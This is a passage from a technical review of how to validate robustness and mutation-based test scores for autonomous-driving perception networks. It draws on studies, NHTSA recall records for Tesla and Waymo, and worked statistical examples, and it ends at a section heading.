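The overall score, LSCD, is the average across classes. Test images far from their centres are supposed to make a more demanding test set.

Vekariya and colleagues made 129 pre-training mutants of three classifiers for digits, house numbers and traffic signs. For each mutant, they calculated LSCD and a mutation score, which is the share of answers that differed from the original classifier's. LSCD's Pearson correlation with the mutation score averaged 0.87, compared with 0.25 for a form of surprise coverage. They concluded that LSCD could replace mutation scores as a measure of test quality that takes little computation.

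Each data point is a mutant rather than a test set, so the correlation shows that LSCD tends to be higher on networks that have changed more, not that better test sets have higher LSCD. Vekariya and colleagues also did not compare either score with an independent outcome, such as real faults detected or errors on images from another source. If mutation scores predict real faults poorly, LSCD would predict them just as poorly even if it matched mutation scores perfectly.

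Plain accuracy also tracked the mutation score more closely than LSCD did, with an average correlation of −0.95. This is partly because the original traffic-sign network classifies 99.71 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly. When the original is correct, a mutant's answer is wrong if and only if it differs from the original's. The mutation score on the ordinary test images is therefore almost exactly the mutant's error rate.

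LSCD might therefore agree with the mutation score only because both depend on accuracy. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures L and M agree once a third, A, has been taken into account:

r(L, M given A) = (r_LM − r_LA × r_MA) / √((1 − r_LA²) × (1 − r_MA²))

Applying this formula to the correlations that Vekariya and colleagues report gives the last column below:

| Images | LSCD and mutation score | Accuracy and mutation score | Accuracy and LSCD | LSCD and mutation score, given accuracy |
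|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.77 | −0.94 | −0.79 | 0.15 |
| House numbers | 0.88 | −0.93 | −0.83 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.98 | −0.99 | −0.98 | 0.18 |

With 40 to 47 mutants per classifier, chance alone could easily produce partial correlations of 0.15 or 0.18. Only the house-number results clearly suggest that LSCD provides information beyond accuracy. The traffic-sign results have the highest correlation in the second column, but their correlation in the last column is close to zero.

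### Circular criteria

A criterion is circular if it depends on the same information as the score it is meant to check. The correlation between accuracy and mutation score is nearly circular because both mostly count the same wrong answers. Selecting data by outcome can also make a check circular. Vekariya and colleagues also generated difficult images by altering ordinary ones and keeping those the network misclassified. On the digits, LSCD rose from about 25 on the original test set to about 57 on the altered images. But LSCD measures distance from the centre of the correct class, and misclassified images are usually far from that centre, so selecting them made a rise almost certain.

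Dong and colleagues found that, on the colour photographs, the improvement in the CLEVER score after retraining correlated moderately with two defence metrics, one of which is the change in accuracy. They thought this made sense because they regard such metrics as less formal measures of robustness. They also questioned how well their formal measures reflect robustness, which is a problem for every correlation in their study. A weak correlation between coverage and the CLEVER score could mean that either or both are poor measures.

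TEASMA's criterion is more independent because the groups come from the original network's errors, not from the mutants. However, the main evidence that a group represents one fault is that its images have similar features. Two images of pedestrians at dusk might have similar features and still be misclassified for different reasons.

### Testing a fragility score

None of these studies tests the shuttle company's robustness score, which is one minus the average killing score. The correlations below 0.1 in TEASMA show that the average is a bad way to grade test sets, but they provide little evidence about whether the network is likely to fail on an image that kills many mutants. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe a tool called PRIMA, which tests the images that kill many mutants first, on the assumption that they are more likely to reveal faults.

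The company could check the assumption on its own network by comparing images instead of networks, which avoids pooling different designs:

1. Calculate the killing score of each image in a set that nobody used for training.
2. Measure outcomes that do not involve mutants, such as the smallest successful attack on each image and the share of errors on other frames of the same scene, filmed in fog or at dusk.
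3. Calculate the rank correlation between the killing scores and each outcome.
4. Repeat the comparison among images on which the network is about equally confident.

The fourth step matters because an image close to a decision boundary usually has a low margin, which is the gap between the network's two highest probabilities. Calculating the margin takes a single run, while a killing score needs a run of every mutant. If the killing score predicts nothing that the margin does not, the company could use the margin instead. Given what Yan and colleagues found, the company should also use more than one kind of attack. It should report results separately for each kind of weather and road.

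A good result would show that the score identifies fragile images within one network, but the company would need many networks to claim that those with better average scores make fewer errors. If 14 independent networks showed a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.81. With 100 independent networks, it would run from 0.34 to 0.63. Dong and colleagues trained 100 networks, but these were 25 originals and three retrained versions of each, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent networks would.

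## Testing a score on pairs of model versions

A score that tracks errors across very different networks may still fail to distinguish a model from its successor. The shuttle company can test this directly by collecting pairs of versions, each a model and its updated, repaired or retrained successor, and checking whether the score is better for the version that other evidence shows to be safer.

### Designing the test

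The test has five steps:

1. Collect pairs and measure the safety of both versions by an outcome that does not depend on the score, such as missed pedestrians on recordings from another city. Keep a pair only if the difference is too large to be chance.
2. Write down which version of each pair is safer and whether its score should be higher or lower.
3. Have one person remove names and dates from the networks and put each pair in random order.
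4. Have someone else, who does not know which version is safer, calculate both scores with settings that the team fixed in advance.
5. Reveal the answers and count the pairs in which the safer version had the better score.

The second step matters for mutation-based scores because people can explain a change in either direction. A lower average killing score, for example, can mean a steadier network or weaker test images. Anyone who chooses between these explanations after seeing the result can make every pair look like a success.

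In some pairs, the two scores will differ by less than the noise floor, the difference that retraining alone can cause. The company should decide beforehand how to count these pairs. If the score is right on 12 of 20 pairs, wrong on 3 and within the noise floor on 5, its success rate is 80 per cent if those 5 are excluded and 60 per cent if they count as failures. The lower figure is more relevant to a release decision, because a difference within the noise floor does not help the company choose between versions.

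Suppose the score picks the safer version in 15 of 20 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 2 per cent of the time, so the score probably contains some information. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 51 to 91 per cent, so the score could be hardly better than guessing. Even with 75 of 100 pairs right, the interval would run from 65 to 83 per cent.

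These intervals assume that the pairs are independent. Six successive versions of one network form 15 pairs, but those pairs reuse the same six versions. If each version is safer than the last, anything that grows with every update, such as total training time, would rank all 15 pairs correctly.

The company should also compare the score with the simple rule that the newer version is safer. If the newer version is safer in 15 of the 20 pairs, the rule gets those 15 right without measuring anything. The collection therefore needs plenty of updates that made the network less safe, such as ones the company later withdrew.

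The share of bad updates also affects how much the company can learn from a score. Suppose nine in ten updates make the shuttles safer, and the safer version gets the better score 75 per cent of the time, whether it is the old one or the new one. The chance that an update is safer then rises from 90 to about 96 per cent when the score goes up, and falls only to 75 per cent when it goes down.

### Where pairs come from

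The easiest way to obtain a pair is to degrade a model deliberately. An engineer takes a driving model, which turns camera images into steering commands, and trains a worse version by leaving out night-time images or corrupting some of the steering labels. The engineer then runs both versions on the same simulated roads and counts how often each leaves its lane. Engineers can make as many pairs as computing time allows and make the damage as mild as they like.

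The weakness of these pairs is that someone chose how to damage the models. If the degraded models and the score's mutants were both trained on mislabelled data, the score will probably look better than it would on real updates. Damage also tends to reduce accuracy, so plain accuracy may identify the worse version just as well.

Simulator results also depend on the set-up. In *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Ali converted more than 32,000 road scenarios for a different kind of simulator with almost no loss of geometric accuracy, but the driver-assistance models still differed substantially in which scenarios they passed or failed. The company should therefore check that the same version of a pair comes out safer on more than one set of roads, and preferably in a second simulator.

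Repaired models are closer to ordinary updates. Engineers find a fault, correct the data, the training program or the weights, and keep both versions. Researchers have used such pairs to judge how realistic mutants are, but the pairs are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Morovati and colleagues, who found that only 3.48 per cent of GitHub issues and 2.93 per cent of Stack Overflow posts about deep learning faults were reproducible. A repair may also help only with the failures it targeted. If engineers retrain a network on 50 foggy scenes and then test it on the same 50, an improvement may show only that the network has learned those scenes.

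Recalled driving software provides pairs of versions from actual use. The manufacturer has reported that one version had a safety defect and that the other corrects it, and the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes the recall files. In two recent cases, however, it was difficult to establish that the corrected version was safer.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

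Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver supervises. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA analysed 956 crashes and found 467 relevant to its inquiry. In at least 13 fatal crashes, driver misuse that NHTSA considered foreseeable appeared to play a role. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

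On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles, although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that the company disagreed with NHTSA's findings. The remedy was a five-part software update that included larger warning text, closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system had repeatedly forced to take over.

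NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and on the same day opened another, into whether the remedy worked. In NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it gives its reasons, which include crashes of updated vehicles and its own preliminary tests. A letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides 20 of these later crashes into the same three types as before:

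| Type of crash | First investigation | Vehicles with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crashes barely changed. The remedy may have had no effect, or it may have reduced all three types by the same proportion. With only 20 crashes, the percentages are also very uncertain.

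The number of crashes is also hard to interpret without the distance driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for vehicles with and without the remedy. Comparing the two groups over the same weeks would rule out the season as an explanation for any difference, although people who install an update early may drive differently from those who install it late. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had predicted how well the changes would prevent crashes. In Fortune (2024), the safety researcher Phil Koopman doubted that there was much analysis showing that the remedy would improve safety.

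It was unclear what the update consisted of. Drivers have to switch one part on and can switch it off again. Tesla also adjusted the attentiveness checks after their release and sent out separate updates to reduce hydroplaning and some high-speed collisions. If crashes had fallen, it would have been hard to say which change was responsible. When NHTSA's testers obscured the camera, they found no difference in when the old and new versions began their warnings.

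According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the remedy by January 2026. That figure does not show whether the remedy prevented any crashes. Closing an inquiry would not show that either. Electrek reports that NHTSA closed an inquiry into Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that brings a parked car to its owner, after six updates. NHTSA cited the small number and low severity of the incidents, but stated that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

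The Autopilot recall would also be a poor test of a network's robustness score, even with complete crash data. None of the five changes concerned how Autopilot recognises objects, so a score for its perception network could stay the same while safety improved.

### Waymo's school bus recall

In Waymo's case, an earlier update had introduced the fault. The company's robotaxis sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software already had features to avoid blocking buses, and these had not caused the problem before the release. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the robotaxi as being in the bus's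 way, so the robotaxi drove on.

A new prediction component can do better on its own tests and still cause this kind of fault, because the fault appears only when the component is combined with another feature. Waymo learned of the fault from incidents on the road. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after validation that it describes as successful. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

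Waymo believed its updates had meaningfully improved performance, according to *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025). But school officials in Austin, Texas, pointed to at least three incidents after the fix was complete (The Washington Times, 2025).

A later incident in Austin involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that a robotaxi stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A test of the driving software that assumed the assistant would answer correctly would have missed this failure.

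In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

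The fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 50 more weeks passed before the new inquiry. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. The rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6 a week, or by 73 per cent. But if all 30 happened in the 15 weeks between the fix and March, the rate over those weeks would have been 2.0 a week. The fix would then have achieved very little, and later changes would deserve most of the credit for the decline.

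Weeks are also a crude measure of exposure. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, but the relevant exposure is how often a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus, which drops sharply when schools close for the summer. Schools may also have started checking their bus cameras more carefully after the first reports, which would raise the number of known incidents even if the software hadn't changed.

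The most useful pair for validating a score in this case would be the August release and the version before it, because the August release was worse around school buses. If the August release scored better, the score would be misleading about this behaviour, though it could still be right about the rest of the driving. Outsiders cannot run this comparison without Waymo's software.

Other remedies change the conditions of use. After a robotaxi slowed but did not stop for a flooded road in April 2026, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles drive while it developed a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). For robotaxis that had driven into freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists new software together with operational changes and more remote assistance. In both cases, incidents could become rarer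 even if the networks had not improved.

### Errors that an update introduces

An input that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. Overall error counts hide these flips. Suppose the shuttle company tests both versions of its network on 10,000 images, and errors fall from 300 to 270:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,600 | 100 |
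| Old version wrong | 130 | 170 |

The update fixed 130 errors and introduced 100 new ones, a negative flip rate of 1 per cent. Those 100 errors make up 37 per cent of the new version's errors.

McNemar's test checks whether the fixes outnumber the new errors by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 9,770 images on which both versions were right or both were wrong. If the update made no difference on average, each of the other 230 images would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error. With b fixes and c new errors, the test statistic is:

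χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (130 − 100)² / 230 = 3.91

This approximate formula gives a p-value of about 0.048, and an exact calculation gives about 0.056, so the result is borderline. If the update had fixed 40 errors and made 10 new ones, the total would also have fallen from 300 to 270, but p would be about 0.00002. A test that treated the two error counts as coming from separate sets of images would give p ≈ 0.20 in both cases, because it would not use the pairing.

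The test assumes that the images are independent, but frames from the same video are not. At 25 frames a second, all 100 new errors could come from one pedestrian whom the network misses for four seconds. The company should count scenes instead of frames, or include only one frame from each scene.

McNemar's test also treats all errors as equally serious. If a new error causes on average more than 1.3 times as much harm as a fixed one, the update increases the expected harm on these images even though it reduces the number of errors. This could easily happen if most of the fixed errors are confusions between cars and vans and some of the new ones are missed pedestrians.

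A test set made up of past failures cannot reveal negative flips. On the old version's 300 errors, the new version would get 130 right and appear to have removed 43 per cent of them. The set would contain none of the 100 new errors, because the old version got those images right. On such a set, even an unaltered retrained copy would look better than the old version, since it would get some of the 300 right by chance. Because retraining alone can cause flips, the company should count those between two separately trained copies of the old version before it attributes any to the update.

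The company can also use negative flips to validate a killing score image by image. It can calculate the old version's killing scores before the update and later check whether the images with high scores flipped more often. If they did, the scores could help it decide which scenes to retest, even if the average score ranks whole versions poorly.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Both versions should face the same disturbances. For a score based on image noise, this means adding identical noise to identical images. For post-training mutants, it means changing the same neurons by the same random amounts. If s is the standard deviation that the choice of disturbances causes in each score, and ρ is the correlation between the two versions' errors, the standard deviation of the difference is:

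s × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

With s = 0.02 and ρ = 0.8, this is about 0.013, compared with 0.028 for independent disturbances. Matching neurons helps only if the new version started from the old weights. After training from scratch, the neuron in the same position probably has a different role.

Attacks are an exception. An image that the tester altered to fool the old version may not fool the new one, even if the new one is just as easy to attack. The tester should therefore attack each version separately, using the same kind of attack and the same computing time.

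The two versions should also be scored on the same images, preferably the 9,600 that both get right. Otherwise, the new version's score includes the 130 images that only it gets right, many of which probably lie close to a decision boundary.

The test should also control for accuracy by including pairs that have equal accuracy on ordinary images but differ in safety, for example because one version misses more pedestrians in fog. The company could look for such pairs by training several copies of each version and matching the ones with the closest accuracy. If the score predicts which version is safer only when their accuracy differs, it may be measuring only accuracy.

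The company can also use accuracy to predict the safer version in each pair of the full collection. Suppose the score is right on 15 of 20 pairs and accuracy on 14. If both are right on 12 pairs, then the score alone is right on 3, accuracy alone is right on 2 and both are wrong on 3. Only the five pairs where they disagree can show which predicts better, and three to two is too close to favor the score. If they disagreed on ten pairs and the score were right on nine, McNemar's exact test would give p ≈ 0.02.

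Finally, the company should hold back some pairs until it has chosen the operators, filters and strengths. A useless score has a 2 per cent chance of being right on at least 15 of 20 pairs. If engineers try 20 unrelated useless settings on the same pairs, the chance that at least one does this well is about 34 per cent. The held-out pairs should come from different networks, since two pairs from the same series of updates may share peculiarities.

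### The rescaling check

Engineers can also test a score on two networks that behave identically. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive factor c:

ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z)

If an engineer multiplies one layer's weights and biases by c and divides the next layer's weights by c, the two changes cancel out. The table shows this for a network with one input, one ReLU neuron and one output, where c is 10 and the input is 1:

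| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 2 | 20 |
| Second weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Output after adding 0.1 to the first weight | 6.3 | 6.03 |
| Output after adding 0.1 to the second weight | 6.2 | 8 |
| Output after increasing either weight by 5% | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they are equally accurate and equally easy to attack. But adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output by 0.2 in the original network and by 2 in the rescaled one. A score based on adding noise of a fixed size to the weights can therefore differ between them, even though they would behave identically in a shuttle.

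An engineer can easily run this check by rescaling a few pairs of neighbouring layers in the released network, confirming that its answers have not changed, and recalculating the score. Factors such as 2 or 8 work well because computers can normally multiply and divide by powers of two without rounding errors. Layers with other activation functions or with connections that skip a layer may need different treatment.

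DeepMutation's Gaussian fuzzing, with its fixed σ, is likely to fail the check. The DeepMutation++ version may fail too, because it limits the size of each weight to 1 and would turn a weight of 20 into 1. MuFF's weight inhibitor and operators that block whole neurons should pass if they alter the same weights or neurons in both networks.

If a score fails the check, a rise after an update may reflect only a change in the size of the weights. An update could easily cause such a change, for instance through a different setting for weight decay, which keeps weights small during training. The change in size does matter on hardware that disturbs weights by a fixed amount, because the rescaled network would be more fragile there. Passing the check is only weak evidence for a score, since plain accuracy passes it too.

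### When the score becomes the target

Research on adversarial examples provides the clearest cases of updates that raised a score without making the network more robust. Many attacks use the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. In gradient masking, an update makes the gradient useless to these attacks, so they fail and robust accuracy rises, although damaging changes to the image still exist.

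Suppose developers add a step that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change in brightness usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. But with a limit of 4/255, an attacker can push about half of the pixels across a rounding boundary, which changes each of those pixels by 16 brightness levels. The attacker can find the most harmful changes just by leaving out the rounding step when calculating the gradient.

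*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to work around this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences whose developers had tried to test them against attacks adapted to each one. In 2024, a group that again included Carlini and Tramèr found severe gradient masking in a defence that combines a network's answers at several image resolutions, and their attacks removed most of its apparent robustness.

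Each of these defences forms a version pair with the undefended network. The defended version scored far higher under the original attack, but a better attack greatly reduced or eliminated the difference. Even without a new attack, a score is suspicious if an attack that does not use the gradient succeeds more often than one that does, or if accuracy stays high when the attacker can change the image without limit.

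This can happen without dishonesty, because developers try many changes and keep the ones that improve the score. That favours changes that disable the test as well as changes that strengthen the network. Mutation-based scores have the same weakness. If a developer multiplies all the weights and biases in a classifier's last layer by 10, every label stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes. But fixed-size noise in that layer has only a tenth of its former relative effect, so the killing scores fall.

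A success rate from old version pairs may therefore stop applying once developers start targeting the score, because the old pairs come from updates made for other reasons. If the shuttle company plans to reward its engineers for raising the score from 0.84, its test collection should include updates made specifically to raise it, and people who did not work on those updates should measure safety.

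## From the network alone to the whole system

In the company's shuttles, other software uses the perception network's labels to track objects, plan a path and steer. Each movement changes the next camera image. Offline testing leaves out this loop because engineers run the network on fixed recordings and compare its outputs with the correct ones. In closed-loop testing, they run the network in a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and measure what the vehicle does. Most of the evidence linking scores to errors comes from offline tests, so the company still has to check whether fewer errors on recordings mean safer driving.

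### How small errors cancel out or add up

Errors accumulate most visibly in a steering network, which turns each camera image directly into a steering angle. Suppose such a network steers one degree too far to the right on a straight road, in a car with 2.7 metres between its axles. The car then follows a circle with a radius R of about 155 metres, and after a distance s it is off course by roughly

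offset ≈ s² / (2R)

This comes to 0.3 metres after 10 metres of driving and 1.3 metres after 20, which takes 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h. If the errors alternate between right and left, they mostly cancel out and the car stays near the centre of its lane. The usual offline measure cannot distinguish the two cases, because it ignores direction:

mean absolute error = Σ |correct angle − predicted angle| / number of images

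It is one degree for both.

A car can also recover if the network steers it back when the images show it off-centre. Recordings of a careful human driver contain few such images, so an offline test provides little evidence about recovery.

Other systems absorb errors or pass them on in different ways. Tracking software that combines several video frames may compensate when the network misses a pedestrian in one of them. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that finds and removes a laptop's screws, replaces the screen and reassembles the laptop. If the robot detects a screw wrongly, the error affects the later steps and can leave the job unfinished or damage parts.

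### Offline and closed-loop results compared

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested two steering networks offline and online in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and added a third in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition and were trained on recordings of a human driver in sunny weather.

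The larger study used 90 simulated scenarios with different roads, weather and surroundings. For the offline test, the simulator produced a series of images with the correct steering angles, and Ul Haq and colleagues calculated each network's mean absolute error. For the closed-loop test, each network steered the simulated car, and the researchers recorded the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. They counted a distance of about one metre or more as unsafe.

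They chose a matching limit for the offline tests, counting a mean error of 2.5 degrees or more as a failure. A car that heads 2.5 degrees off course at 30 km/h moves about one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed closed-loop | Failed both | Failed offline, passed closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
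| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 |
| All | 44 | 150 | 74 | 2 |

The two tests disagreed in 152 of 270 cases, and in 150 of those the offline result was too optimistic. In one scenario, the error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

In the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, large offline errors led to severe safety violations in 74 of 76 cases, although the researchers conclude that this always happened. In the other two cases, the offline error was just over the limit and the car drifted just under one metre. The researchers attribute this to short roads, which gave the car too little time to drift further.

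The offline test was also a poor guide to which network drove best. Chauffeur failed it in 15 scenarios and Autumn in 37, so Chauffeur looked much safer, but in the closed loop they failed in 72 and 76 scenarios respectively.

Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Codevilla and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between offline error and driving performance. The correlation was stronger when they added images from cameras pointing left and right, and when they used absolute instead of squared errors.

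Engineers would save a lot of time if they knew when an offline test was enough. Ul Haq and colleagues searched more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate, for conditions under which offline and online tests agree. The rules they found differed from network to network and predicted agreement with at most 71 per cent accuracy. The researchers still expect offline testing to be enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs do not change what the camera records next.

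### Scores as warnings and as clearances

In the closed loop, 83 per cent of the 270 runs were unsafe. Even among runs that had passed the offline test, 77 per cent were unsafe, compared with 97 per cent among those that had failed it.

These networks drove badly in the simulator, and a company close to release would expect far fewer unsafe runs. The offline test flagged 74 of the 224 unsafe runs (33 per cent) and 2 of the 46 safe ones (4 per cent). If those rates stayed the same but only 10 per cent of runs were unsafe, a run that failed the offline test would have about a 46 per cent chance of being unsafe, and one that passed would still have about a 7 per cent chance. The 46 per cent figure is very uncertain because the 4 per cent rate used to calculate it is based on just two runs.

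On these figures, a bad offline result is a good reason to delay a release and investigate, although it may be a false alarm, while a good result is only a weak reason to release. The shuttle company could block an update if its robustness score clearly drops, and use a rise only to qualify the update for closed-loop tests. Ul Haq and colleagues measured steering errors rather than robustness scores, so the company would need to check whether the pattern holds for its own score. But any score calculated on fixed images misses errors that build up over time.

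### Measuring how well a car drives

Because crashes are rare, the company would benefit from a criterion that also detects worse driving that doesn't lead to a crash. To find one, Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, collected 126 measures from research on human drivers, such as variation in speed and distance from the centre of the lane. They kept 26 that suited their simulator, which had only one car.

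They then asked 63 people with driving licences to rate short video clips on a five-point scale. The clips showed the steering network DAVE-2, or a mutant of it, driving on three tracks. The best single measure, average distance from the lane centre, had a correlation of −0.64 with the ratings. Of the 26 measures, 25 correlated significantly with the ratings on at least one track, but only 13 did when all tracks were combined. With 26 measures and three tracks, chance alone would produce about four significant results. The raters agreed only loosely with one another.

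Jahangirova and colleagues turned the measures into an alarm. Driving on a section of road x counts as good only if every measure m stays within its threshold t:

m₁(x) ≤ t₁ and m₂(x) ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ(x) ≤ tₙ

They set the thresholds using DAVE-2 and its mutants, then tested them on the Chauffeur network and 33 of its mutants. They had already removed every mutant that crashed or crossed a line, so the alarm had to detect milder deterioration. With seven measures, the alarm detected 24 of the 33 mutants and gave no false alarms. With two measures and looser settings, it detected all 33, with false alarms on 7 per cent of road sections.

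The perfect detection rate depends on a lenient rule, which counted a mutant as detected if it set off the alarm on at least one section of road. The unaltered network set off the alarm on two of 28 sections (the 7 per cent), so it would have counted as detected too. The 73 per cent is therefore more informative, although it comes from the best of 28 combinations of settings on the test network.

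The thresholds also transferred unpredictably. Some that raised no false alarms on DAVE-2 raised them on up to 39 per cent of Chauffeur's sections. If the shuttle company used such an alarm to compare versions, it would have to recheck the false alarm rate after each update. It would also need measures that involve other road users, since a shuttle can stay in its lane and still hit a pedestrian.

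### The same disturbances at two levels

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) applied 32 kinds of image disturbance to a single component and to a whole driving system. It left out disturbances that would make an image useless even to a human driver, such as turning it upside down.

The component was a network that labels every pixel as road, vehicle, traffic light and so on. Its score was the intersection over union, which for each class is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The system was a version of DAVE-2 that controls steering and speed. It drove ten roads at five strengths of each disturbance, which makes 50 drives per disturbance, in each of two simulators called Udacity and Donkey Car. Some of the results were:

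| Disturbance | Pixel-labelling score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Scattered pixels greatly reduced the labelling score but hardly affected the driving. Sharpening did not change the average labelling score but caused 20 of the 50 Udacity drives to fail.

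The full results cover 31 disturbances at both levels, counting raised and lowered saturation separately. The Spearman correlation between the labelling score and the share of drives completed is 0.04 for Udacity and −0.31 for Donkey Car. The component test therefore did not help predict which disturbances would cause problems in simulated driving. However, the two levels used different networks, tasks and images, and a network's own score may better predict how the system containing it performs.

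Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared DAVE-2 before and after retraining it on disturbed images from new roads. The update reduced failures but made the ride rougher. Failed drives on the test roads fell from 12 to 6 in fog, from 8 to 3 in rain and from 5 to 3 in normal weather. But the car's sideways movement became less smooth in almost every kind of weather, and in normal weather jitter rose from 2.3 to 5.2 per cent. Part of that increase may come from difficult roads that only the retrained network finished, because the jitter figures include only completed drives.

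### Which detection errors matter

If closed-loop tests take too long, engineers can weight offline errors by how much they are likely to affect the vehicle. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* compared two ways of doing this (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024).

The Object Criticality Model gives each object a weight from 0 to 1, based on its distance, whether it is on a collision course and how soon it could collide. Suppose three cars have weights of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1. A detector that misses any one of them has found two thirds of the cars. In terms of criticality, it has found 92 per cent if it misses the last car but only 23 per cent if it misses the first. Rønnestad and colleagues combined this weighted recall R with a weighted precision P, which penalises detections of cars that do not exist:

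criticality score = 2PR / (P + R)

The other measure, planning KL divergence (PKL), uses path-planning software to predict where the vehicle will go, first from the correct objects and then from the detected ones. PKL measures how far apart the two predictions are. A value of 0 means that the detection errors did not change the plan.

Rønnestad and colleagues calculated both measures on real recordings, and then again after adding false cars or removing detected ones near the vehicle. In one scene, the vehicle was turning right at a junction while two cars passed in front of it. The two detectors, PointPillars and SSN, had these results:

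| Detections | Criticality score (higher is better), PointPillars | Criticality score, SSN | PKL (lower is better), PointPillars | PKL, SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.693 | 0.955 | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| One false car added | 0.633 | 0.845 | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car removed | 0.556 | 0.799 | 4.50 | 3.31 |

On the unaltered detections, the measures ranked the detectors in opposite orders. PointPillars detected two non-existent cars almost directly ahead, which lowered its criticality score but hardly changed the planned path. With a third false car, the path changed drastically. Removing SSN's correct detection of the nearest car brought its planned path closer to the ideal one, so two errors partly cancelled out.

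Across 894 unaltered scenes, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was only 0.32. It reached 0.60 in scenes with at most four cars, some of which the researchers had hidden from the detector. In scenes with added false cars, it stayed between 0.20 and 0.27.

Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both measures indicate safety from different perspectives and that engineers should use them together. Both measures got worse as the number of added errors grew. This is a fairly easy test, however, because the errors were close to the vehicle and the criticality model gives nearby objects more weight by design. The study did not compare either measure with driving outcomes. PKL also depends on the planner, so its value could change if the shuttle company updated its planning software, even if the perception network stayed the same.

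### Mutants of industrial robots

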